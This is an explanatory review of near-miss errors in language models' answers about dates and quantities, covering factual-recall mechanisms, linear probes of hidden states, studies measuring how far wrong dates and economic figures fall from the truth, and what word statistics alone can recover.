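# Near-miss errors in language models' answers about dates and quantities

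## What a near-miss error is and what could cause it

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use them to look up facts, many of which are numbers, such as the year of someone's birth, the population of a town or the height of a mountain. When a model gets such a number wrong, its answer is often close to the correct one. For example, the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Answering 1904 is a different sort of mistake from answering 1957, and both differ from declining to answer. The answer 1904 suggests that the model has some rough information about the date, though a model could also give that answer if it had no information about Popper's birth and only had information about what kind of person he was.

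Real cases have the same ambiguity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. The chatbots dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three years are close, but all three titles were wrong and the chatbots named three different universities, so an invented answer can evidently include a close year.

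Researchers have also found that language models internally carry information about dates and quantities, which simple methods can read only approximately. The models' answers may be approximate because this internal information is, but judging that explanation requires knowing what else could produce a close wrong answer.

### Attributes, hidden states and probes

A numeric attribute is a number that belongs to a particular thing, such as Popper's birth year or a town's population. A near-miss error is a wrong numeric answer that is much closer to the true value than an uninformed guess would be expected to be. How close that is depends on what the guesser is assumed to know. An error of two years in Popper's birth year is remarkably small if the guess could be drawn from people of all periods, but someone who had never heard of him would be off by roughly ten years if they knew only that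 he was a twentieth-century philosopher from Vienna. For quantities such as population, the ratio between the answer and the true value matters more than the difference. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) lists the population of the Turkish town of Akhisar as 173,026, so an answer of 170,000 is less than 2 percent off. The same error of 3,026 people would be a gross error for a village.

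A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step, such as a word, part of a word, or some digits. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examines Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. These models write 1904 in two steps, as 190 and then 4. Llama 2 writes one digit at a time, so it takes four steps.

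The model passes the text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token position, called the hidden state. In the Llama 2 models this list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The layer updates the hidden state by adding the outputs of both parts to it.

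A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property from the hidden state. A linear probe for birth year multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Researchers choose the weights to fit a large set of people and then test the formula on people outside that set. The internal estimate is the value that a probe reads for a numeric attribute, whether or not the model uses that value. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted their probes to the true dates and places, whereas Heinzerling and Inui fitted theirs to the model's own answers. The first kind of probe measures what can be read from the hidden state about the world, and the second measures what can be read about the coming answer, so a study of errors cannot treat them as interchangeable.

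The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the prediction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a formula that always gives the average scores 0. A high score shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and record how the answer changes, a method called patching. Heinzerling and Inui, for instance, could make Llama 2, which normally gives Popper's birth year correctly, answer with later and later years.

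All of this requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from those with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), released between 2023 and 2025.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard outline of how language models recall facts comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked the flow of information between chosen positions at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

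Recall happened in three steps. First, the early layers assembled the name at its last token and added information associated with it. Next, information about the question (here, "owned by") moved to the end of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then picked out the attribute that fit the question and carried it from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produced the answer. Blocking the path from the name cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, and blocking the path from the question cut it by 35 to 45 percent.

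The early layers add broad information. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the words most strongly associated with GPT-J's hidden state included "music", "piano" and "composition". A hidden state for Popper would presumably be associated with "philosopher" and "Vienna" in the same way, whether or not it contained anything about 1902.

Later work supports the general outline but finds that the details are more complicated. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that the name is ready early, on average after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts only at layer 15 or 20. Several layers had to act in turn, and for about four facts in five a second set of layers could do the same job. They conclude that the common picture of facts stored in particular feed-forward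 layers is misleading. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) points towards a more compact mechanism, identifying single neurons in early layers that are each tied to one named thing. Suppressing one of these neurons blocks recall about that thing. The effect is clear in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models tested.

Model families also differ in how they recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced recall mainly to early feed-forward parts in GPT and Llama models but to early attention in Qwen models. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models which continent a country is in, and separated the models' information about the country named in the question from their information about the continent. In Qwen, changing the country information at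 earlier layers altered the answer. Changing it at later layers had less effect, because the answer by then depended on the continent information. The timing was different in Gemma and Llama.

Then the model has to write the answer. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that in arithmetic, middle-to-late layers compute the result and the last layers convert it into tokens. If the same is true of recalled numbers, representing a value and converting it into tokens are separate steps, and either can fail.

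Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Hochman and colleagues did the same, and also required single-token answers, which excludes most years. The outline therefore describes successful recall, mostly of words, and shows only where a near miss could arise.

### Numerals in the prompt and values recalled

Two lines of research on numbers in language models are easy to confuse. One studies how a model represents a numeral that appears in the prompt, as in "Which is larger, 1902 or 1904?" The other studies how it represents a value that is not in the prompt, as in "In what year was Karl Popper born?"

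Models can represent numerals in the prompt very precisely. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered the exact integer from the model's initial code for a number token with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model they tried. They used a probe designed for wave-like patterns in these codes, which did better than linear probes. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the patterns so similar across model families that the codes are broadly interchangeable. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) surveys other work that describes circular, linear and helix-like arrangements. For years written in the prompt, *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that early layers represent their numerical size and deeper layers represent their distance from a reference time.

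How accurately researchers can read a number's size from a language model depends on the text and the probe. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, read the size of numerals from Mistral-7B with a median error of about 2.3 percent for artificial prompts and about 19 percent for scientific papers.

None of this shows that a model represents Popper's birth year precisely. The model only has to preserve the digits of a numeral in the prompt, but it has to retrieve an unstated birth year from its parameters, and its success depends on how often and how clearly the training text gave that year. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) includes the question "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?", which requires comparing numbers but involves unstated values, because it contains two names and no years. Evidence about unstated values bears directly on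 near misses, while evidence about numerals matters mainly for the writing step, because each digit the model writes becomes part of its input.

### Four explanations

A close wrong answer could come about in at least four ways:

- **A coarse internal estimate.** The hidden state places Popper's birth around 1900, without fixing the year, and the model writes a year from that range.
- **A group guess.** The model answers from the kind of thing in question, for instance with a typical birth year for Viennese philosophers of the twentieth century.
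- **A slip in writing the digits.** The hidden state carries 1902, but the model writes a wrong digit.
- **Exact recall of the wrong value.** The model reproduces a real figure that is out of date or belongs to something similar, such as an old census total or the birth year of a colleague.

More than one can be at work in the same answer. Taken singly, they predict different things.

| Explanation | Spread of errors | Effect of fame | Last digits | Hidden state and answer |
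|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse internal estimate | Dense near the true value, thinning with distance | Errors shrink steadily as the thing becomes better known | No special pattern, unless the model rounds | Both miss in the same direction; moving the estimate moves the answer |
| Group guess | As wide as the group; answers bunch at its typical value | Common for obscure things, rare for famous ones | Round or habitual endings | Hidden state gives the group and nothing more about the individual |
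| Slip in writing the digits | Mostly one wrong digit: out by 1 to 9, or by a multiple of 10 or 100 | Weak | Wrong digits lean towards those the model favours | Hidden state fits the true value; the answer does not |
| Exact recall of the wrong value | Isolated misses of any size, each matching a real figure | Mixed, since famous things have more figures in print | As in genuine records, often unrounded | Both agree on the same wrong value |

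The way models learn gives some support to the group guess. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies. The model first learned how birth dates, employers and other attributes were distributed over the whole population. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model with no information about individuals, before it began to learn who had which attribute. It was slowest to learn about people who appeared rarely in the text. A model that has seen little about someone may therefore know little more than the general distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a plausible mechanism for such guesses, in which attention components promote answers typical of the question regardless of whom it is about.

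One result fits this explanation less well. Once Zucchet and colleagues' model had begun to learn about individuals, it gave confident wrong values for people it had never seen, instead of spreading its predictions over the values found in the population. A guess based on the group can therefore look confident. Kalai and colleagues point to training and tests that reward guessing as a reason models answer at all in such cases.

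A group guess should also err toward the group's typical value. If the typical birth year is 1920, the model will date a member born in 1902 too late and one born in 1938 too early. A coarse estimate would not consistently err in that direction unless the model combined it with the group average, as a well-fitted predictor would.

The last digit of an answer is weak evidence of whether a model guessed. *One Size Fits None* (2026) finds that when models recommend how to divide an investment and cannot search the web, 89 to 100 percent of their percentages are multiples of 5, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, which suggests that guesses tend to be round. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that chat models avoid round numbers when asked simply to choose a number, while the same models before chat training do not. Guessed years might therefore end in 0 more or less often than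 chance would predict, depending on the model and the task. Round population figures are also ambiguous because people round them in print.

The evidence for slips comes from arithmetic. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) gave open models problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and in Mistral-7B this preference was even stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. The preference arose mainly in the last layers, where one would expect a writing fault. These results don't show whether it affects recalled dates. The size of the error a slip causes depends on how the number is split into tokens. If a model writes 1902 as 190 and 2, and only the second token is wrong, the answer is still in the right decade.

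Exact recall of the wrong value is the hardest of the four to recognise from the answer alone, because one has to find the figure the model reproduced. Models do seem more likely to give familiar numbers. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed a model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau upwards, it jumped to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, figures they connect with China and the world.

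### Where a coarse estimate and a group guess coincide

The first two explanations can overlap, because a coarse estimate may be built from group membership. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem for their own probes. Suppose the hidden state contains a marker for each country but no latitudes. A linear probe can give each marker a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre. It will then place every French town at the latitude of the centre of France, and it will score well even though the model represents no positions. A probe could estimate birth years in the same way from markers for nationality, occupation and period.

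A high R² does not rule this out. If people's birth years are spread evenly over a thousand years, a probe that can recover only the century and always predicts that century's midpoint has an R² of 0.99, but it is wrong by 25 years on average.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the idea by leaving out whole countries or centuries when they fitted the probes. In Llama 2 70B, the error score for places rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5. The score for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the probes for dates were not simply memorising a value for each century. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the model could still be combining groups that cut across centuries. With enough overlapping groups (Viennese, philosopher, emigrant of the 1930s), a guess based on groups becomes hard to distinguish from partial knowledge of the person. It is therefore more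 useful to compare people who share the obvious groups. If the internal estimate still puts the older of two Viennese philosophers earlier, it contains information that those groups do not supply.

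## How far wrong dates and quantities fall from the truth

Most tests of factual knowledge mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model that says Popper was born in 1904 (he was born in 1902) scores no better than one that says 1957. A few studies have recorded how far answers fall from the truth, mainly for historical events and economic statistics, and found that many wrong answers are close. However, few of these studies compare the model with a group guess, and a small error is hard to interpret without that comparison.

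### Dating historical events

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested dates most directly, in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They collected short descriptions of major events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages on individual years, and dropped any that contained a year. One event is the death of former Pope Benedict XVI at the age of 95, which happened on 31 December 2022. They asked six models for the year, the month and year, or the full date, with 3,000 events at each level of precision. A script extracted the date from each reply and counted it as correct only if it matched exactly.

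| Model | Year correct (%) | Month and year correct (%) | Full date correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Jamba 1.5 52B | 75.4 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Command R+ 104B | 75.5 | 47.2 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

Every model did much better on years than on full dates, where accuracy was 27 percent lower for GPT-4 and 75 percent lower for Llama 3.1. Wallat and colleagues suggest that models know dates up to a certain precision. But a model that knew some dates exactly and others not at all would show the same drop if its training text gave the year of an event more often than the day. Qwen and Jamba got the full date right more often than the month and year, although a correct full date includes both. This may be because the sets of events differed or because the models had trouble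 with the month format.

The paper shows the size of the errors only for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six models, and gives no average error. Most of its answers were fairly close to the true year, but 53 percent were exactly right, so this could be true even if only a few of the wrong answers were close. Many were far off, and the worst missed by more than 300 years. The events span only 273 years, so that answer must have fallen outside the period, and any year within it would have been closer.

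Llama 3.1 also tended to give dates that were too recent, possibly because recent years appear more often in training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted years in the text used to train another model, OLMo 2. The most frequent were 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. If Llama's training text is similar, its answers might lean towards the years people write about most when the model has not learned a date well.

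An earlier study, *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024), examined "off-by-X" errors in questions rather than in answers. The researchers changed the year in about 27,000 questions about news from 1987 to 2007 and gave them to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Moving the year by three lowered the model's performance by 10 percent, and moving it by 20 lowered it by about a third. A slightly wrong year therefore did little harm, although in many such questions the event is clear enough without a year.

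The same study classes near misses in the answers separately, as temporal shifts. When asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, Alpaca named *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995. The researchers estimated how common such shifts are using facts that change over time, such as an athlete's team. Three models named the previous or next team, or the equivalent for other kinds of facts, in 3.9 to 6.3 percent of cases. Much more often, the models ignored the year and gave the same answer for every date, which happened for 21 to 67 percent of the facts.

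### Measuring closeness

The natural measure of error for a year is the difference between the answer and the true value. Percentages are misleading here, because 1957 is only 3 percent more than 1902. For a population, the error can be expressed as a ratio, dividing the larger of the answer and the true value by the smaller. Akhisar has 173,026 inhabitants, so answers of 86,513 and 346,052 are both wrong by a factor of two, even though the second misses by twice as many people.

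Neither measure shows whether an error is smaller than a group guess would produce. A skill score does:

skill score = 1 − (model's mean error ÷ group guess's mean error)

Suppose a baseline guesses the typical birth year for each person's occupation and nationality, and misses by 25 years on average. If a model's wrong answers miss by 4 years on average, it scores 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. If they miss by 22 years, it scores 0.12, which is only slightly better than the baseline. A score of 0 means the model matched the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. For populations, the score can use the logarithm of the ratio between the answer and the true figure instead of the error in years.

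The score depends heavily on the group. If the guesser were better informed and missed by only 10 years, the same two sets of answers would score 0.60 and −1.2. Both averages must also come from the same questions, the ones the model got wrong. These questions are probably about more obscure people than the rest, and the group guess may be more or less accurate for them.

Wallat and colleagues do not include a baseline for guessing, and it is hard to say what it would be for their events. If the events were spread evenly over the period studied, always answering with the midpoint would miss by 68 years on average. But an event's description often suggests roughly when it happened. Someone who knew only that Benedict XVI was a recent pope could guess the year of his death to within a couple of decades.

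*Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) uses the published measure closest to the skill score. The paper tested six open models on 3,434 questions whose answers were dates or durations, and divided the models' errors by how far the correct answers typically lie from their average. A score of 1 is about as good as always answering with that average, and lower is better. All six models scored above 1, which would make their skill scores negative.

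That result is weak evidence about recall, however, because about half the questions came with a Wikipedia table and the rest involved calculations or invented facts. A few enormous errors also seem to dominate the averages. On the questions with tables, answers that were too low had a mean scaled error of 0.55, while those that were too high had a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 335. The scaling may be part of the reason. The text describes dividing by the average deviation, but the printed formula divides each error by that particular answer's deviation, which would greatly inflate errors on typical values. When Qwen2.5-7B dated the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship to 2018 instead of 2009, its scaled error was 5.12, which implies a divisor of less than two years.

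*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures in another way how well an uninformed guesser can do. It tests models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which contains no record of later events. The models judged whether US economic growth in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 was above or below 2 percent, and were scored on how often they rated a strong quarter above a weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, so general expectations about dates and periods were evidently enough to beat chance on those later quarters.

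Six of the seven ordinary models tested did better than a comparison model that could not know the outcomes, so they probably remembered something about growth. They could tell strong years from weak ones, but there was too little data to show whether they remembered individual quarters. The test shows why chance is the wrong baseline, but its questions have only two possible answers and it does not measure how far wrong figures are from the true ones.

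### Putting events in order

A model with only approximate dates should be able to order events that are far apart in time but confuse events that are close together. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for the years of twentieth-century events and kept 100 that it dated correctly, one for each year of the century. They then gave it shuffled lists of these events to sort chronologically, with 20 lists of each length.

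GPT-4.1 always sorted lists of two events correctly. It got the whole order right for 45 percent of the lists of five and 10 percent of the lists of ten, but for none of the lists of 20 or more. It was much better at getting the broad order right. The correlation between true and predicted positions, where 1 means a perfect order, was between 0.93 and 0.96 for lists of 5 to 50 events and 0.79 for lists of 100.

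It did somewhat better when most of the events were 50 to 200 years apart, getting 55 percent of the lists of five and 20 percent of the lists of ten completely correct. But there were only 20 lists of each length, so each improvement amounts to about two more correct lists.

GPT-4.1 produced these results even though it had already given the exact year of every event, so a model that has the exact values can still give an approximate answer. The difficulty must have arisen in using the dates to sort a long list. In a similar test with US presidents, two models that reasoned at length before answering, GPT-5 at its medium and high reasoning settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, sorted every list perfectly, including the full list of 43. In one example, Claude first wrote out the presidents' terms of office and then sorted the names.

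Wallat and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked which of two events came first. GPT-4 was right 54 percent of the time for events in the same year, 70 percent for events ten years apart and 87 percent for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 stayed at about 50 percent even for events a century apart, although it could date more than half of events to the exact year. The results for Gemma, Qwen and Jamba are less reliable because the paper prints identical scores for gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years, which suggests a copying error.

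Another approach is to measure how the probability a model gives an answer changes with the date in the question. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,003 facts and 18 open models. For example, it compared the probability of the answer "Barack Obama" when the question was who was president in 2011 with its probability when the year was 1998. On average, the probability was highest within the period when the fact was true and fell gradually outside it.

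This is what one would expect if models had graded knowledge, which narrows a value to a range without fixing it. But the average covers many facts and models, and it would also look gradual if the individual drops were sharp but came at different distances. The pattern for individual facts was often irregular. Even the most reliable model, a version of Gemma 2 27B, preferred every correct date to every incorrect one for only 6 percent of the facts.

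### Economic figures and newer models

The best published measurements of errors in quantities are for economic statistics. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o could give some past levels of the S&P 500 share index exactly, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. It could not do this for dates after its training data ended in October 2023. It recalled share prices more accurately for prominent companies than for others.

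Economists at the US Federal Reserve found larger errors in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked the model for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers to each question. The table gives the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, in percentage points.

| Statistic | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
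| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Growth in real GDP | 3.68 | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Growth in industrial production | 13.45 | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The errors shrink towards the present, which could mean that the model knows more about recent decades. But Crane and colleagues point out that the economy was also more volatile in the earlier decades, so a guess based on the typical value would have been less accurate then too. Unemployment changes slowly, so someone who remembered only the figure for a neighbouring quarter would usually be close. A skill score would help distinguish these possibilities, but Crane and colleagues do not calculate one.

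Claude's answers for GDP followed booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. One possible explanation is that it blends the figures for neighbouring quarters into a coarse estimate. To test this, the economists checked whether its errors were related to unexpected growth in the following quarter. A simple comparison showed no relationship, but one appeared for 1960–1989 and 1990–2024 when they accounted for current, past and expected growth. They regard this as preliminary evidence.

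*Profit Mirage* (2025) reports a score of about 85 percent for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on questions about past share prices. An answer within 1 percent of the true price earned full credit, and one within 3 percent earned half. Prices often move by less than that in a few days, so a model could score well by remembering roughly what a share cost that month.

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) describe near misses by models released in 2026 but do not measure them. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 past events that people had bet on online. In their main example, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy in 2024 but dated the ceremony to 22 September instead of 15 September. Both days were Sundays, so the model may have known only roughly when the ceremony takes place.

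The grading in that study hides such errors. The AI grader was told to accept figures within about 10 percent of the truth and to penalise dates that were wrong by months or years, but not by days, so the scores can't show how large the errors were. No one seems to have published a measurement of how far the newest models' wrong dates fall from the truth. The economic studies do not cover the populations of towns or countries either.

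### Disputed, changing and outdated values

Some answers look like near misses because more than one reference value is defensible. Governments revise their GDP figures after first publishing them, sometimes substantially. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the revised figures, its answers resembled a mixture of about 59 percent revised figure and 41 percent first figure. When they asked for the first figures, the proportions were roughly reversed. Part of the error measured against one official figure therefore comes from memory of the other. For the 2010s, Claude's error was 1.07 percentage points for revised figures and 0.55 for first figures.

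Ambiguous questions also produce near misses. If someone was born in 1950 and the question asks how old they were in 1980, both 29 and 30 can be right. In the study by Abbood and colleagues, 49 percent of the wrong answers to questions with Wikipedia tables were off by exactly one. Most of these involved durations. Questions that asked for a calendar year made up 18 percent of the set but only 6 percent of the off-by-one errors.

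Populations pose a further problem because they change. If a town grows by 1 percent a year and a model gives a ten-year-old census figure, the answer will be about 9 percent too low. It will look like a good estimate, although the model has recalled a real figure exactly. A fair test would have to specify the year and the town's boundaries.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Qwen3-235B estimated US unemployment at 3.9 percent in two successive months, when the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 percent. The paper attributes the error to an outdated figure. The unchanged answer suggests that the model was repeating a value it had learned earlier, although an error of half a percentage point could pass for a slightly inaccurate estimate.

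Models also make the opposite error, giving a fact that is true today when the question concerns the past. This was the most common error in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026), which tested conversations with several related questions. Sometimes only the date is wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes models that correctly said a tradition was on UNESCO's heritage list but gave the wrong date for its listing.

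Comparing a model's answers with past values as well as the current one can reveal which are outdated. *Set the Clock* (2024) did this for questions whose answers had changed over time, and found that one model's answers to 3,875 of 6,619 questions had been true at some point. The same check would work for populations, but a rounded answer such as 170,000 may match some old figure by chance. An exact match with an unrounded figure would be much stronger evidence that the model had recalled an outdated value.

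## How precisely probes read dates and places from hidden states

A coarse internal estimate can explain near misses only if its errors are about as large as the errors in the answers. An estimate that is usually off by several decades would not lead a model to say 1904 instead of 1902. Most of the evidence comes from probes of Llama 2 models, which were released in 2023 and have 7 to 70 billion parameters. These probes have high R² scores, but the scores still correspond to large errors in years.

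### Fitting and testing a probe

To read years of death from a model, researchers collect the names of thousands of people whose years of death they know. They run each name through the model and save the hidden state at the name's last token, where the early layers have gathered information about the person. They set aside the hidden states for some of the people and fit the probe to the rest.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Most studies of this kind use ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. It minimises

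Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the year of death of person i, hᵢ is the hidden state for that person's name, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the years and hidden states are both measured from their averages, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where H is a table with one row per person and I is the identity matrix. Researchers usually choose λ by leaving out each person in turn and keeping the value that best predicts the people left out.

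The penalty is needed because a formula with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. They break the hidden states down into directions that are uncorrelated with one another, and show that the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the year ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of people. Along some directions the hidden states hardly vary. Without a penalty, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so even a tiny chance correlation produces a huge weight.

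One experiment fitted probes to predict birth years from the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Without a penalty in the fitting, the probe's squared error was 5 percent of the variance in birth years for people in the fitting set, but 38 percent for people outside it. With a penalty, the figures were 27 and 28 percent. Only scores on held-out names are informative, because the probe without a penalty was much more accurate on the names used to fit it but less accurate on new ones. R² is one minus the squared error as a share of the variance, so the scores on held-out names were 0.62 without a penalty and 0.72 with one.

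### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark produced the best-known results of this kind. They built six datasets, three of places and three of things with dates. One of the dated sets covers historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 people for each decade of death, chosen by a rough measure of fame. The table gives the R² of their linear probes on held-out names.

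| Names | Number | Value predicted | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
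| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, a family of open models trained on about a seventh as much text. The low scores for New York probably reflect how obscure most of its schools, churches and bridges are.

Gurnee and Tegmark also replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, which could pick up curved relationships. This hardly improved the predictions. For year of death in the 70B model, R² rose from 0.835 to 0.839. They concluded that the model represents time and place linearly, or at least in a way that a linear formula can read.

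Gurnee and Tegmark also reduced the hidden states to the few directions along which they varied most. The probes needed far fewer directions to put names in roughly the right order than to give accurate values. They suggest that the model has its own scale for time and that the probe needs the extra directions to convert that scale into calendar years.

They see these results as evidence that language models learn more than a large collection of superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". But they caution that a map and a timeline are not in themselves a model of how the world works.

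### What R² means in years

R² has no units, so it does not say how many years a probe is off by. To find out, one needs the standard deviation of the true values, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. The typical error, in the sense of the root mean squared error, is

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − R²)

A probe's typical error, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the true values, is the square root of 1 − R², so a high R² can still leave large errors. The R² of 0.91 for places worldwide in Llama 2 70B leaves an error of √0.09, or 30 percent of the standard deviation. The R² of about 0.78 for year of death in the 7B model leaves 47 percent. If the true dates had a standard deviation of 100 years, these scores would mean typical errors of 30 and 47 years.

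The same formula gives rough errors for the three sets of dates in Llama 2 70B. The spread for historical figures comes from standard deviations published in a later study of the same people. The other two spreads are estimates that assume the dates are distributed evenly over the period.

| Names | Period | R² | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.84 | about 450 years | about 180 years |
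| Songs, films and books | 1950 to 2020 | 0.89 | about 20 years | about 7 years |
| Headlines | 2010 to 2020 | 0.75 | about 3 years | about 1.5 years |

The headlines have the lowest R² but by far the smallest error, because they all come from a single decade. R² is therefore a poor way to compare precision between datasets. For historical figures, a typical error of two years would require an R² of 0.99998.

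The worst predictions weigh heavily in this measure, so the error for a typical person is smaller. For year of death in Llama 2 7B, the formula gives an error of about 210 years, but half of the predictions are within 95 years of the truth. If the errors followed a bell curve, the median error would be about 140 years. The probe must therefore do fairly well on many people and very badly on some.

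### What word statistics can do without a language model

The median of 95 years comes from *World Properties without World Models*, in which Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the probes' success requires a language model. Long before chatbots, researchers had already found that they could recover facts about places from the words that appear near the places' names.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, measured how similar the contexts of 50 large American cities' names were in three newspapers. They arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts were close together, and compared the result with a real map. The correlations were modest, from 0.28 for the *New York Times* to 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*. But they did not fit the arrangement to the true coordinates, so any geographic information in it came from the newspapers.

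Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, fitted a formula to known values to predict hundreds of a country's attributes from the static word vector for its name. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from which words occur together. They measured how far each prediction put the country from its true rank among all countries. A score of 0.07 means the predicted rank was off by 7 percent of the length of the list.

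| Attribute of a country | Error from word vectors | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The country vectors predicted location very well, population less well, and founding dates worse than guessing the average, although only 61 countries had a founding date on record. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar calling codes, so a vector that reflects a country's region also predicts its calling code. Numeric country codes, by contrast, run roughly in alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with how people write about a country.

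Gupta and colleagues explain why word vectors are poor at encoding exact values. A name's vector blends all the contexts in which the name appears, so a single sentence that states a figure barely affects it. Word vectors can therefore place something among similar things, but they cannot easily record the exact value of a particular attribute.

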